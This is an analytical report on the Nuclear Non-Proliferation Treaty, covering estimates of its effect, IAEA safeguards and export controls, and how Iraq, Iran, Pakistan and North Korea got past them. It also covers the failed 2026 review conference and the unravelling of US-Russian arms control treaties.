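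In a given year, a treaty member had an estimated 1.14 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 6.65 percent for a non-member. If these chances stayed the same and each year were independent, about 29 percent of members and 87 percent of non-members would start a weapons programme within 30 years.

Those totals are not believable for countries in general. The treaty has 186 non-nuclear members, and 29 percent of them would be about 54 countries. CSIS names five members that secretly worked towards a bomb: Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria. Taiwan and South Korea also did weapons work after ratifying, which makes at least seven.

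The 30-year calculation is misleading because weapons programmes last for years. Suppose one of ten non-members pursues the bomb for 20 years out of 30 and the other nine never do. Countries are then pursuing the bomb in 20 of 300 country-years, or 6.7 percent, yet only one country in ten ever sought it. Matching may also have left a sample of countries with more reason than most to want nuclear weapons.

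The ratio between the two rates is more informative than the rates themselves. Non-members were almost six times as likely as similar members to be pursuing weapons in a given year. But this ratio seems to overstate the treaty's effect. If it also applied to the number of countries, about 40 members would have done weapons work without the treaty, instead of the seven that did.

Fuhrmann and Lupu also listed 13 quantitative studies of the treaty. Six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The studies disagree partly because few countries have ever built a bomb and most weapons programmes were secret, so changing the start date of one or two programmes can change a study's result.

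### Why governments joined

A bigger problem in measuring the treaty's effect is that governments chose whether to join. In CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Bressler describes three types of member. The first never wanted nuclear weapons, so it gave up nothing by joining. The second wanted them but joined reluctantly, because of pressure from allies, the offer of nuclear technology or fear of becoming an outcast, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then kept it from building them. In the third, new leaders wanted the bomb after earlier leaders had joined, but they stayed in the treaty because expelling the inspectors would have revealed their plans.

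The treaty restrains the second and third types but not the first. Outsiders can't reliably tell the types apart, because a government that secretly wants the bomb will deny it.

Selection alone can make treaty members much less likely than non-members to seek the bomb, because countries that don't want it are more likely to join. Suppose ten countries out of 100 want the bomb and the treaty changes no country's behaviour. The other 90 all join, and so do four of the ten, to look innocent. About 4 percent of members would then seek the bomb, compared with all six non-members.

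Matching reduces this problem but can't remove it, because researchers can match countries only on what they can observe. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden difference between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse their result. A smaller difference could still make the treaty look much more effective than it was.

A fair test would need something close to a lottery, in which some countries joined the treaty and others didn't for reasons unrelated to whether they wanted weapons, and nobody has found one. Bressler thinks the question may be "fundamentally unidentified", the economists' term for a question that no available data could answer. He still considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's study strong evidence if the hidden differences between members and non-members are small.

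### Countries that gave up weapons work

Individual cases can show what changed a government's mind. In the six below, the order of events matters as much as the outcome.

| Country | Weapons work | Ratified or joined the NPT | Probable main reason for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Talks with France and Italy on joint production, 1957–58 | 1975 | American protection |
| South Korea | Secret programme in the 1970s | 1975 | American pressure |
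| Taiwan | Secret work until 1988 | 1970 | American pressure |
| South Africa | Six bombs, dismantled by 1991 | 1991 | Political change at home and in the region |
| Argentina | Enrichment plant built in secret under military rule | 1995 | Civilian government, better relations with Brazil |
| Brazil | Secret military programme, ended in 1990 | 1998 | Civilian government, better relations with Argentina |

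South Korea began its nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971. It ratified the NPT in 1975 but still planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. It cancelled the purchase in January 1976, after American officials threatened the alliance. Taiwan was a party to the NPT from 1970 and IAEA inspectors visited its research reactor, but weapons work continued. The United States forced Taiwan to shut the reactor in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear official who had been working for the CIA defected.

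In both countries, American power achieved what the treaty alone had not. Anderson, Bell and Tretter argue in *The End of Inhibition?* (2023) that persuading and coercing allies as well as adversaries in this way helped keep proliferation slow. A gentler version of the argument fits West Germany, where the United States stationed troops and which it promised to defend. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Hal Brands asks how much of the restraint in West Germany and South Korea came from the American promise of defence and how much from the troops who made it believable.

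American pressure would have been harder to sustain if the Soviet Union had let its own allies build weapons. In a 2015 article, Coe and Vaynman argue that the two superpowers colluded. Each restrained its own side, so they shared the burden and neither could exploit the other's restraint. In their account, the superpowers could coerce a few countries only because most complied willingly in exchange for the treaty's benefits. China's 1964 test had surprised both superpowers and given them a reason to cooperate. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in the forum, thinks Coe and Vaynman give too little weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany.

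Collusion does not easily explain why Argentina, Brazil, France and China joined the treaty after the Cold War, or why members made it permanent. The United States may by then have been strong enough to act without a partner, but changes within South America better explain the decisions of Argentina and Brazil. Elected governments replaced military ones in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985, and the two countries opened their nuclear plants to each other before either joined the NPT. South Africa dismantled its bombs as Cuban troops left Angola and white rule was ending. American pressure had helped persuade it not to reveal its weapons, according to Brands, but had not stopped it from building them.

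Ratification did not by itself end weapons work in any of these six countries. Four stopped before they joined, and two continued afterwards. But the six are not a fair sample. The table would omit a government that never started a programme because it expected inspectors to find one. It also omits countries such as Canada, which could have built a bomb early and chose not to, although the treaty probably had little to do with that choice.

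The strongest evidence for the treaty is that no member has built nuclear weapons while its plants were under the required inspections. Inspections have missed secret work, as the next section explains, but a government that wants a bomb must either hide its programme or leave the treaty, and leaving alerts other governments. The treaty has no means of enforcement, but with it, powerful governments know where to apply pressure and have a legal reason to do so. For example, American officials could accuse Taiwan of breaking a promise instead of just objecting to its policy.

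Suppose, as a rough calculation, that the treaty halved the number of members that sought the bomb, a much smaller effect than Fuhrmann and Lupu found. Without it, 14 members would have tried instead of seven. Only North Korea succeeded among the seven, and at that rate the 14 would have produced two nuclear states, one more than in reality. Of the six non-members that tried, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa built weapons, while Argentina and Brazil did not. At that higher rate, about nine of the 14 would have succeeded, eight more than in reality. The two rates imply a world with between ten and 17 nuclear states instead of nine. These numbers are too small for a precise estimate, but even one fewer nuclear state is a considerable benefit.

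### The 2026 review conference

Members review the treaty every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. On 22 May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row. In 2015 the United States blocked the document because of a dispute over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

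The immediate obstacle at the 2026 review conference was a sentence in the draft stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to the members. Elbahtimy, who watched the final day, notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) that this spared both countries having to block it in public.

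By then the draft had shrunk from 13 pages to eight. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists language that negotiators removed or weakened, including passages on the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START and promises not to use nuclear weapons first. Negotiators also dropped the principle that making the treaty permanent did not entitle the five to keep their weapons forever. The final draft called for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions", rather than for negotiations.

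The American delegate blamed Iran for holding the members hostage and said the conference might have made the review process irrelevant. The head of Russia's delegation pointed to Israeli and American actions, according to Kommersant. Ireland, speaking for a group that includes Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, said it had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told those states they were wrong to assume that other countries would keep their promises if the nuclear-weapon states did not.

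Analysts disagree about whether Iran was the main problem. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, sees a third deadlock over a single regional issue and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks this explanation hides how weak the draft was. The draft supports Wan, because even if Iran and the United States had settled their dispute, members would have adopted a document with less on disarmament than many of them wanted.

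Analysts also disagree about how much the failure to agree on a final document matters. NTI compares review conferences to the yearly climate summits, which can be useful without producing a strong agreement, and notes that the treaty's legal obligations remain in force. Elbahtimy calls the argument that members don't need a final document "self-soothing", because a treaty depends on governments continuing to accept its authority. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* warns that governments increasingly treat the promise to disarm and the promise not to acquire weapons as separate obligations.

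There is little evidence that slow disarmament drives countries to build the bomb. The world's arsenals grew for 16 years after the treaty took effect, and no member left during that time. In 1985, with arsenals near their peak, the superpowers still cooperated to reach consensus at the treaty's review conference (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026). None of the six countries in the table stopped its weapons work because the nuclear-weapon states had disarmed. But resentment over slow disarmament could weaken the treaty by making non-nuclear states less willing to accept stricter inspections or support sanctions.

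Doubts about American protection may be more dangerous. Anderson and colleagues argued in 2023 that American policy against proliferation was becoming less effective. The Quincy Institute, an American research group that favours military restraint, warns that US allies near Russia and China could decide to acquire their own nuclear weapons. Less than two months before the 2026 conference, France's president announced closer nuclear cooperation with eight European partners, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). If this reassures the partners, it could give them less reason to build their own weapons, much as American protection did for West Germany.

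## Controls on nuclear materials and equipment, and how states got past them

The NPT's non-nuclear members promise not to build nuclear weapons, and other governments control materials and equipment to make that promise hard to break. These controls rely on fissile material being the hardest part of a bomb to get. The basic physics has been widely known since the 1940s, but enrichment and plutonium plants are expensive and need specialised equipment that few companies make. So governments try to keep track of the material and limit who can buy the equipment.

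To get past these controls, a state needs the know-how and the machines, and must then either hide the work or withstand other governments' response. Controls can therefore fail because knowledge leaks, because inspectors and intelligence agencies miss the work, or because governments that know about it choose not to act.

### What inspectors count

President Eisenhower proposed an international nuclear agency in 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and police it. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes that Eisenhower also wanted to make the technology acceptable despite its risks.

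The IAEA's safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. A state declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. For each plant, inspectors take the amount present at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find. They also take samples, check seals and review camera footage.

The basic unit of IAEA safeguards is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough for one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more). For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency plans its visits partly around how fast a state could turn each material into bomb parts. It estimates that this would take about a week for plutonium metal and three to twelve months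 for low-enriched uranium.

Accounting works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, and less well for powders, liquids and gases, which they have to measure. If a hypothetical plant separated 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 percent, its books could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, without any theft. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals.

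Safeguards coverage also varies by country. Non-nuclear members of the NPT accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. They may withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine reactors, after arranging this with the IAEA. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states only at plants they volunteer. The IAEA found that the inspected items in India, Israel and Pakistan stayed in peaceful use in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That finding doesn't cover the plants that supply their weapons.

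### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had not joined the NPT and no inspectors were checking the reactor, so the suppliers had only India's promise of peaceful use.

Some NPT members had been meeting since 1971 under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to decide which exports should require safeguards. Their "trigger list" covered nuclear material and equipment specially made to process or produce it. But France, a major supplier, had not joined the NPT and did not take part. After India's test, seven suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

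The group published its first guidelines in 1978. They included a trigger list like Zangger's, but also a request that members be cautious about selling enrichment and plutonium plants, even to buyers who accepted inspections. A second list, adopted in 1992, covers dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses but could also be a major help in building a bomb.

The guidelines are not legally binding. Each government writes its own export laws and decides which exports to license, so a buyer can look for the country with the weakest controls. The group was founded in response to India's nuclear test, but in 2008, at American urging, it exempted India from its main rule even though India still kept some plants closed to inspectors. Supporters said the exemption would bring more Indian reactors under safeguards, while critics said it rewarded India for staying outside the NPT.

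### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In June 1981 Israel bombed a French-supplied reactor there. Iraq then began a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and inspectors did not enter. Iraq bought machine tools and other industrial equipment from Western companies and got help with centrifuges from German engineers.

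After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to seize reactor fuel that was under safeguards and make one bomb from it. Inspectors came only about every six months, so Iraq hoped to finish before they noticed. The Gulf War interrupted the plan. The Security Council then gave inspectors far broader powers, and they uncovered a programme that was probably a few years from producing a weapon.

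The main failure was in detection. Inspectors had checked the accuracy of what Iraq declared, but not whether it had left anything out. Export controls had failed too, because much of the equipment was not on the trigger list and some governments approved sales to Iraq while it was fighting Iran.

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to strengthen its inspections, which led in 1997 to a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must provide more information, for example about its uranium mines, and let inspectors visit places it has not declared as nuclear sites. The agency can then conclude that *all* nuclear material in the state is in peaceful use, as it first did in 1999.

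States can choose whether to adopt an Additional Protocol, and more than 140 now have one, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026). A pending US agreement to supply nuclear technology to Saudi Arabia does not require the country to adopt one and relies on a weaker bilateral arrangement. As of early December 2026, Congress could still block the deal. The Saudi crown prince has said his country would build a bomb if Iran did.

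### Fuel and bombs from the same plant

The Additional Protocol helps inspectors find secret plants, but a state can also come close to a bomb using plants it has declared. Enriching uranium to the level used in reactor fuel is the longest part of enriching it for a bomb.

Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and the other 993 are a heavier kind that cannot sustain a bomb's chain reaction. To make typical reactor fuel, which is 4 percent uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 825 of the heavier atoms. At 60 percent, only about 5 heavier atoms are left, and the plant has to remove about 4 of those to reach 90 percent, the usual level for weapons. The effort is not exactly proportional to these numbers, but a state with a large stock of reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment needed for weapons.

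A government can have the latent capability to build a bomb without wanting one. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, at least 5,000 significant quantities, although most of it is in Britain and France. Japan has an Additional Protocol, and there is no sign of a weapons programme.

The NPT does not forbid enrichment, and governments disagree about whether its "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy includes enrichment. Röhrlich observes that most proliferation crises have been about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, and that governments settled this by negotiation.

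### Iran and the 2015 deal

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and bought its first centrifuge designs and parts in secret from 1987. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. In 2009 Western leaders revealed another, built into a mountain at Fordow. Under the IAEA's original rule, a state did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could legally do much of the construction in secret. The agency replaced this rule in the 1990s with one that requires a declaration as soon as a government decides to build. Iran accepted the new rule in 2003 but stopped applying it in 2007, two years before Fordow became public.

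The IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council demanded that it stop enriching uranium. Iran refused, and several rounds of sanctions followed.

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear program. It cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and agreed that for 15 years it would keep no more than about 200 kilograms of enriched uranium, none of it enriched above 3.67 percent. It also applied the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops. In return, the other governments lifted sanctions.

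The negotiators designed these limits around breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. This does not include the additional time needed to build the weapon. Breakout time determines how long other governments have to respond. If inspectors visit every month and breakout takes a year, governments have at least eleven months. If breakout takes two weeks, a state could make the uranium between visits.

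Critics of the deal objected that its main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years, that it did not cover Iran's missiles, and that Iran had never fully explained its earlier weapons work. These were real weaknesses, but the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions.

Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the limits. In early 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended access to its centrifuge workshops, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60 percent. By July 2024 the US Secretary of State put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024) reported in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that Iran's capacity to make weapons-grade uranium was still growing that November.

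By June 2025 Iran had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium, almost 50 times the limit in the deal, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). About 441 kilograms of it was enriched to up to 60 percent. If all of that were at 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, between ten and eleven significant quantities, although Iran would normally have to enrich it further for a weapon.

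### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing for years to explain nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June.

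The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). The strikes also wrecked plants that convert uranium into the forms needed for enrichment and for bombs. But the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, estimated that all the uranium enriched to 60 percent was still at the bombed sites, according to INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute.

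*Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) calls the strikes a major blow to both Iran's programme and international verification. Before the strikes, inspectors had verified 433 of the 441 kilograms in person. Afterwards, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The two agreed in September 2025 on a way to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium.

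In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite pictures showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Grossi attended indirect American-Iranian talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April, and in June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. The memorandum called for at least diluting the enriched uranium inside Iran under IAEA supervision, and for a final deal within 60 days unless both sides agreed to extend the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). Fighting resumed two weeks after the two sides announced the memorandum.

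In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council again. Russia and China voted against, and each has a veto in the Council, so action there is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council did act in 2006. Iran now says it will accept inspections only as part of a wider agreement, and Trump said in November that the United States does not need such an agreement.

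The IAEA does not know exactly where Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) that inspectors had visited only one site in the previous quarter, the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran has not told the agency what happened to its highly enriched uranium.

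Iran first overcame the knowledge barrier by buying centrifuge designs. Detection came late but was good enough to support a deal. The will to enforce that deal then failed in an unusual way, because the United States left it while Iran was complying. Iran reduced inspectors' access in 2021 and, after the strikes, ended most of the access that remained.

The strikes probably left Iran with less ability to enrich uranium than the 2015 deal allowed. But other governments no longer know roughly how long Iran would need to make a bomb, as they did under the deal. They cannot rule out a small hidden plant, partly because inspectors have not seen Iran's centrifuge workshops since 2021. Iran also has more reason to want a bomb. The Arms Control Association reports growing debate in Tehran about building one and leaving the NPT.

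### Pakistan and Khan's network

Pakistan started its weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war to India. It first hoped to get plutonium from a plant that France had agreed to sell. France withdrew from the sale in 1978 under American pressure, but by then Pakistan had another way to get material for a bomb.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for power stations. He had access to secret centrifuge designs and learned which European firms made the parts. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and soon headed its enrichment programme.

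The lists covered complete centrifuges, but Pakistan bought parts and general industrial equipment that were often not listed. It frequently used front companies and suppliers who had little reason to ask questions. In 1978 a member of the British parliament drew attention to a sale of electrical equipment to Pakistan. Britain tightened its rules, but some of the equipment had already left the country.

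Controls on knowledge failed first. Detection mostly worked, since American intelligence knew about Pakistan's enrichment programme by the late 1970s. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest A. Q. Khan in 1975 and again in 1986 so it could keep watching him.

The United States also chose not to enforce its own laws. It cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of the enrichment work, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, it needed Pakistan to supply the Afghan resistance. In 1981 it offered a new aid package of about $3 billion. From 1985 American law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. Presidents did so until 1990, by which time the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. Pakistan had probably been able to build a bomb for several years by then, partly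 with Chinese help, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Khan meanwhile began to sell through his buying network. It supplied Iran from 1987. North Korea received centrifuges in the 1990s, about two dozen according to Pervez Musharraf, who was Pakistan's president when the network became public. Libya ordered an entire enrichment plant, and the network had parts for the plant made in Malaysia and shipped through Dubai. Iraq turned down an offer in 1990 because its officials suspected a trap.

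The export lists were designed for suppliers in industrial countries with export laws. Khan's network supplied designs, parts and advice from places with weak controls, so a buyer no longer needed to approach a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still in dispute. Khan said on television in 2004 that he had acted without authority, but he later retracted that statement.

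British and American intelligence had been watching the network for several years before they acted. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya announced in December that it would give up its programme. It had been talking secretly to Britain and the United States since March and wanted an end to sanctions, so the seizure was probably not the only reason. Libya handed over its equipment and documents describing a bomb design that appeared to be Chinese.

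Khan confessed in February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept Khan under house arrest for five years but never let foreign investigators question him. In April 2004 the Security Council required every state to adopt export controls and to outlaw such trade by private groups. That closed a legal gap, but many governments have been slow to comply.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. It told inspectors that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but their samples indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites that might hold waste from the undeclared separation, and the next month North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

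This time inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration early, when at most one or two bombs' worth of plutonium was missing. Deciding what to do about it was much harder. The United States considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon in 1994, but North Korea could have shelled Seoul in response. China opposed sanctions.

Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that June, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring. In return, an international consortium would build it two power reactors less suited to making weapons, and the United States would arrange deliveries of 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the reactors were running.

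The freeze held for eight years. It stopped one small reactor and the construction of two larger ones, which by American estimates could have made enough plutonium for about 30 bombs a year. But both sides were slow to carry out the rest of the deal. The promised power reactors were years behind schedule, and Congress disliked paying for the oil. North Korea had begun buying equipment for uranium enrichment, which was not directly monitored under the freeze.

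In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. It argued that only one day of the three-month notice remained, because it had used up the rest in 1993. The Security Council took no action against it for leaving.

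Defenders of the Agreed Framework think the United States gave up a working freeze on plutonium because of an enrichment programme that was still years from producing much. Critics answer that North Korea was cheating and would have got a bomb either way. Both arguments have some merit, but ending the freeze made the immediate problem worse. Within months North Korea was extracting enough plutonium for several bombs from about 8,000 fuel rods that inspectors had been monitoring.

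North Korea carried out the first of its six tests in October 2006. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a new enrichment plant with about 2,000 centrifuges, which outsiders had not known about. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it now has about 60 warheads.

North Korea's enrichment programme got past both the controls on knowledge and the efforts to detect it, while the decisive failure in its plutonium programme was in enforcement. The Security Council imposed sanctions after each nuclear test, and by 2017 they covered most of North Korea's exports, but China and Russia did not want to press the country to the point of collapse. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that reported on breaches of the sanctions.

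### What the controls delayed or ended

These failures are the best-known part of the record, and they make the controls look weaker than they were. Weapons programmes have tended to take much longer since the controls were introduced.

| Country | Rough start | First weapon, or end of programme | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | Weapon in 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | Weapon in 1949 | 4 |
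| Britain | 1947 | Weapon in 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1954 | Weapon in 1960 | 6 |
| China | 1955 | Weapon in 1964 | 9 |
| Libya | About 1970 | Ended in 2003, no weapon | 33 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Weapon by about 1987 | 15 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Weapon in 1979 | 5 |
| North Korea | About 1980 | First test in 2006 | 26 |
| Iraq | 1981 | Ended in 1991, no weapon | 10 |

The starting dates are debatable, because governments often do research for years before deciding to build a bomb. Israel and India are left out for that reason, but both had built a nuclear device before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed. Iran is left out because its programme may not be over. It has had secret dealings in enrichment technology since 1987 and had no known weapon by December 2026.

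Controls were probably not the only cause of the delays. Most of the later countries had less industry and fewer scientists than the early ones, and some ran their programmes badly. Libya, for example, left much of its equipment in storage for years. Sabotage and assassination also slowed Iran. South Africa, which developed its own method of enrichment, took no longer than Britain.

China, which was at least as poor as Pakistan, built its bomb in nine years. The Soviet Union openly helped China until about 1960, including with equipment and training for an enrichment plant. Pakistan had to buy much of its equipment secretly and took about fifteen years. Two cases are weak evidence, but the difference is consistent with open supply saving time.

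Controls sometimes redirected a programme without stopping it. When France cancelled the plutonium plant it had agreed to supply, Pakistan relied more heavily on enrichment, which was easier to hide. Iraq made a similar change after Israel bombed its reactor. A ban on sales can also encourage a country to develop its own industry, and nobody can then threaten to cut off its supplies.

The controls did most to end programmes when other governments acted on what they learned. Iraq gave up its nuclear work after a military defeat, under inspections and sanctions. Libya's programme took much less to stop because the country had money but little industry. It had to buy nearly everything, so the exposure of a single network cut off its supply. South Korea needed a French plant, and the United States could press both the buyer and the seller.

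Delay also helped more in some countries than in others. Brazil and Argentina were still working on enrichment when military rule ended, so their elected governments could stop before either country had a bomb. In North Korea, the eight-year freeze kept the arsenal smaller than it would have been, but the same family was in power when the freeze ended and still wanted the bomb.

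## How the agreements came apart

The United States left the 2015 Iran deal while Iran was keeping to it. Every treaty that capped US and Russian nuclear forces or missile defences also ended between 2002 and 2026. Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. He suggests that governments without opposition parties or a free press may find cheating less risky than democracies do.

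### The ABM Treaty

President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left six months later. The treaty's withdrawal clause, like the NPT's, required a statement of reasons. In its note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States cited the spread of long-range missiles and weapons of mass destruction to hostile states and groups. Bush said the treaty hindered work on defences against them.

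The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without accusing Russia of a violation. The dispute was about whether the missile threat justified leaving. The attackers of 11 September 2001 had used no missiles, and North Korea did not test a missile able to reach the American mainland until 2017. *U.S. Withdrawal from the Antiballistic Missile Treaty* (Rusten 2010) describes how President Bush had already made missile defence a priority before the attacks, within four months of taking office, which in all likelihood meant leaving the treaty. President Clinton had faced much the same threat in 2000, with much the same technology, and had put off a decision to deploy missile defences, so the change of president seems to have mattered most.

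Putin called the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and the White House welcomed his statement (*Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal*, 2001). Senator Carl Levin warned of an "action-reaction cycle" in offensive and defensive weapons, according to PBS (2001). Some of that cycle slowly followed. In 2018 Putin announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo, both meant to get around missile defences. Since withdrawing, the United States has built only 44 long-range interceptors, fewer than half the number the treaty allowed, but has placed them at sites the treaty prohibited.

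### The INF Treaty

In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, later identified as the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, just below the 500 at which the ban began. It also complained that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later.

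The American accusation now looks right. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that photographs of debris confirm Russia has used the 9M729 in Ukraine. Debris does not establish the missile's range, but a Ukrainian military source said one fired in October 2025 flew more than 1,200 kilometres.

Russia's violation was only one cause of the treaty's end, since the United States stayed in for five years after announcing the violation. China had never joined and had built a large force of missiles with the banned ranges, and some American officials wanted such missiles for Asia. Putin had complained in 2007 that Russia's neighbours could have these weapons while Russia could not. Perkovich argues that cheating can be a sign that the military balance has shifted against one party since it signed. That would help explain Russia's behaviour without excusing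 it.

### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let more than 30 countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left in November 2020, citing Russian violations. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and refused flights near its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. Russia said the Kaliningrad limit protected civilian air traffic and pointed to American restrictions over Hawaii.

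American officials also said Russia was using the flights to study targets in the United States, a case of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. America's European allies faced the same restrictions and observation flights but stayed in the treaty. The United States had less to lose by leaving because it had better satellites, and the Trump administration was more sceptical of arms control than the allies' governments were. Russia left in December 2021.

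### New START

The United States tried to resume New START inspections in August 2022, after the pandemic pause. Russia refused, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching American bases. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, blaming Western support for Ukraine, which he said included help with drone attacks on Russian nuclear bomber bases. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and stopped sending its own data that spring.

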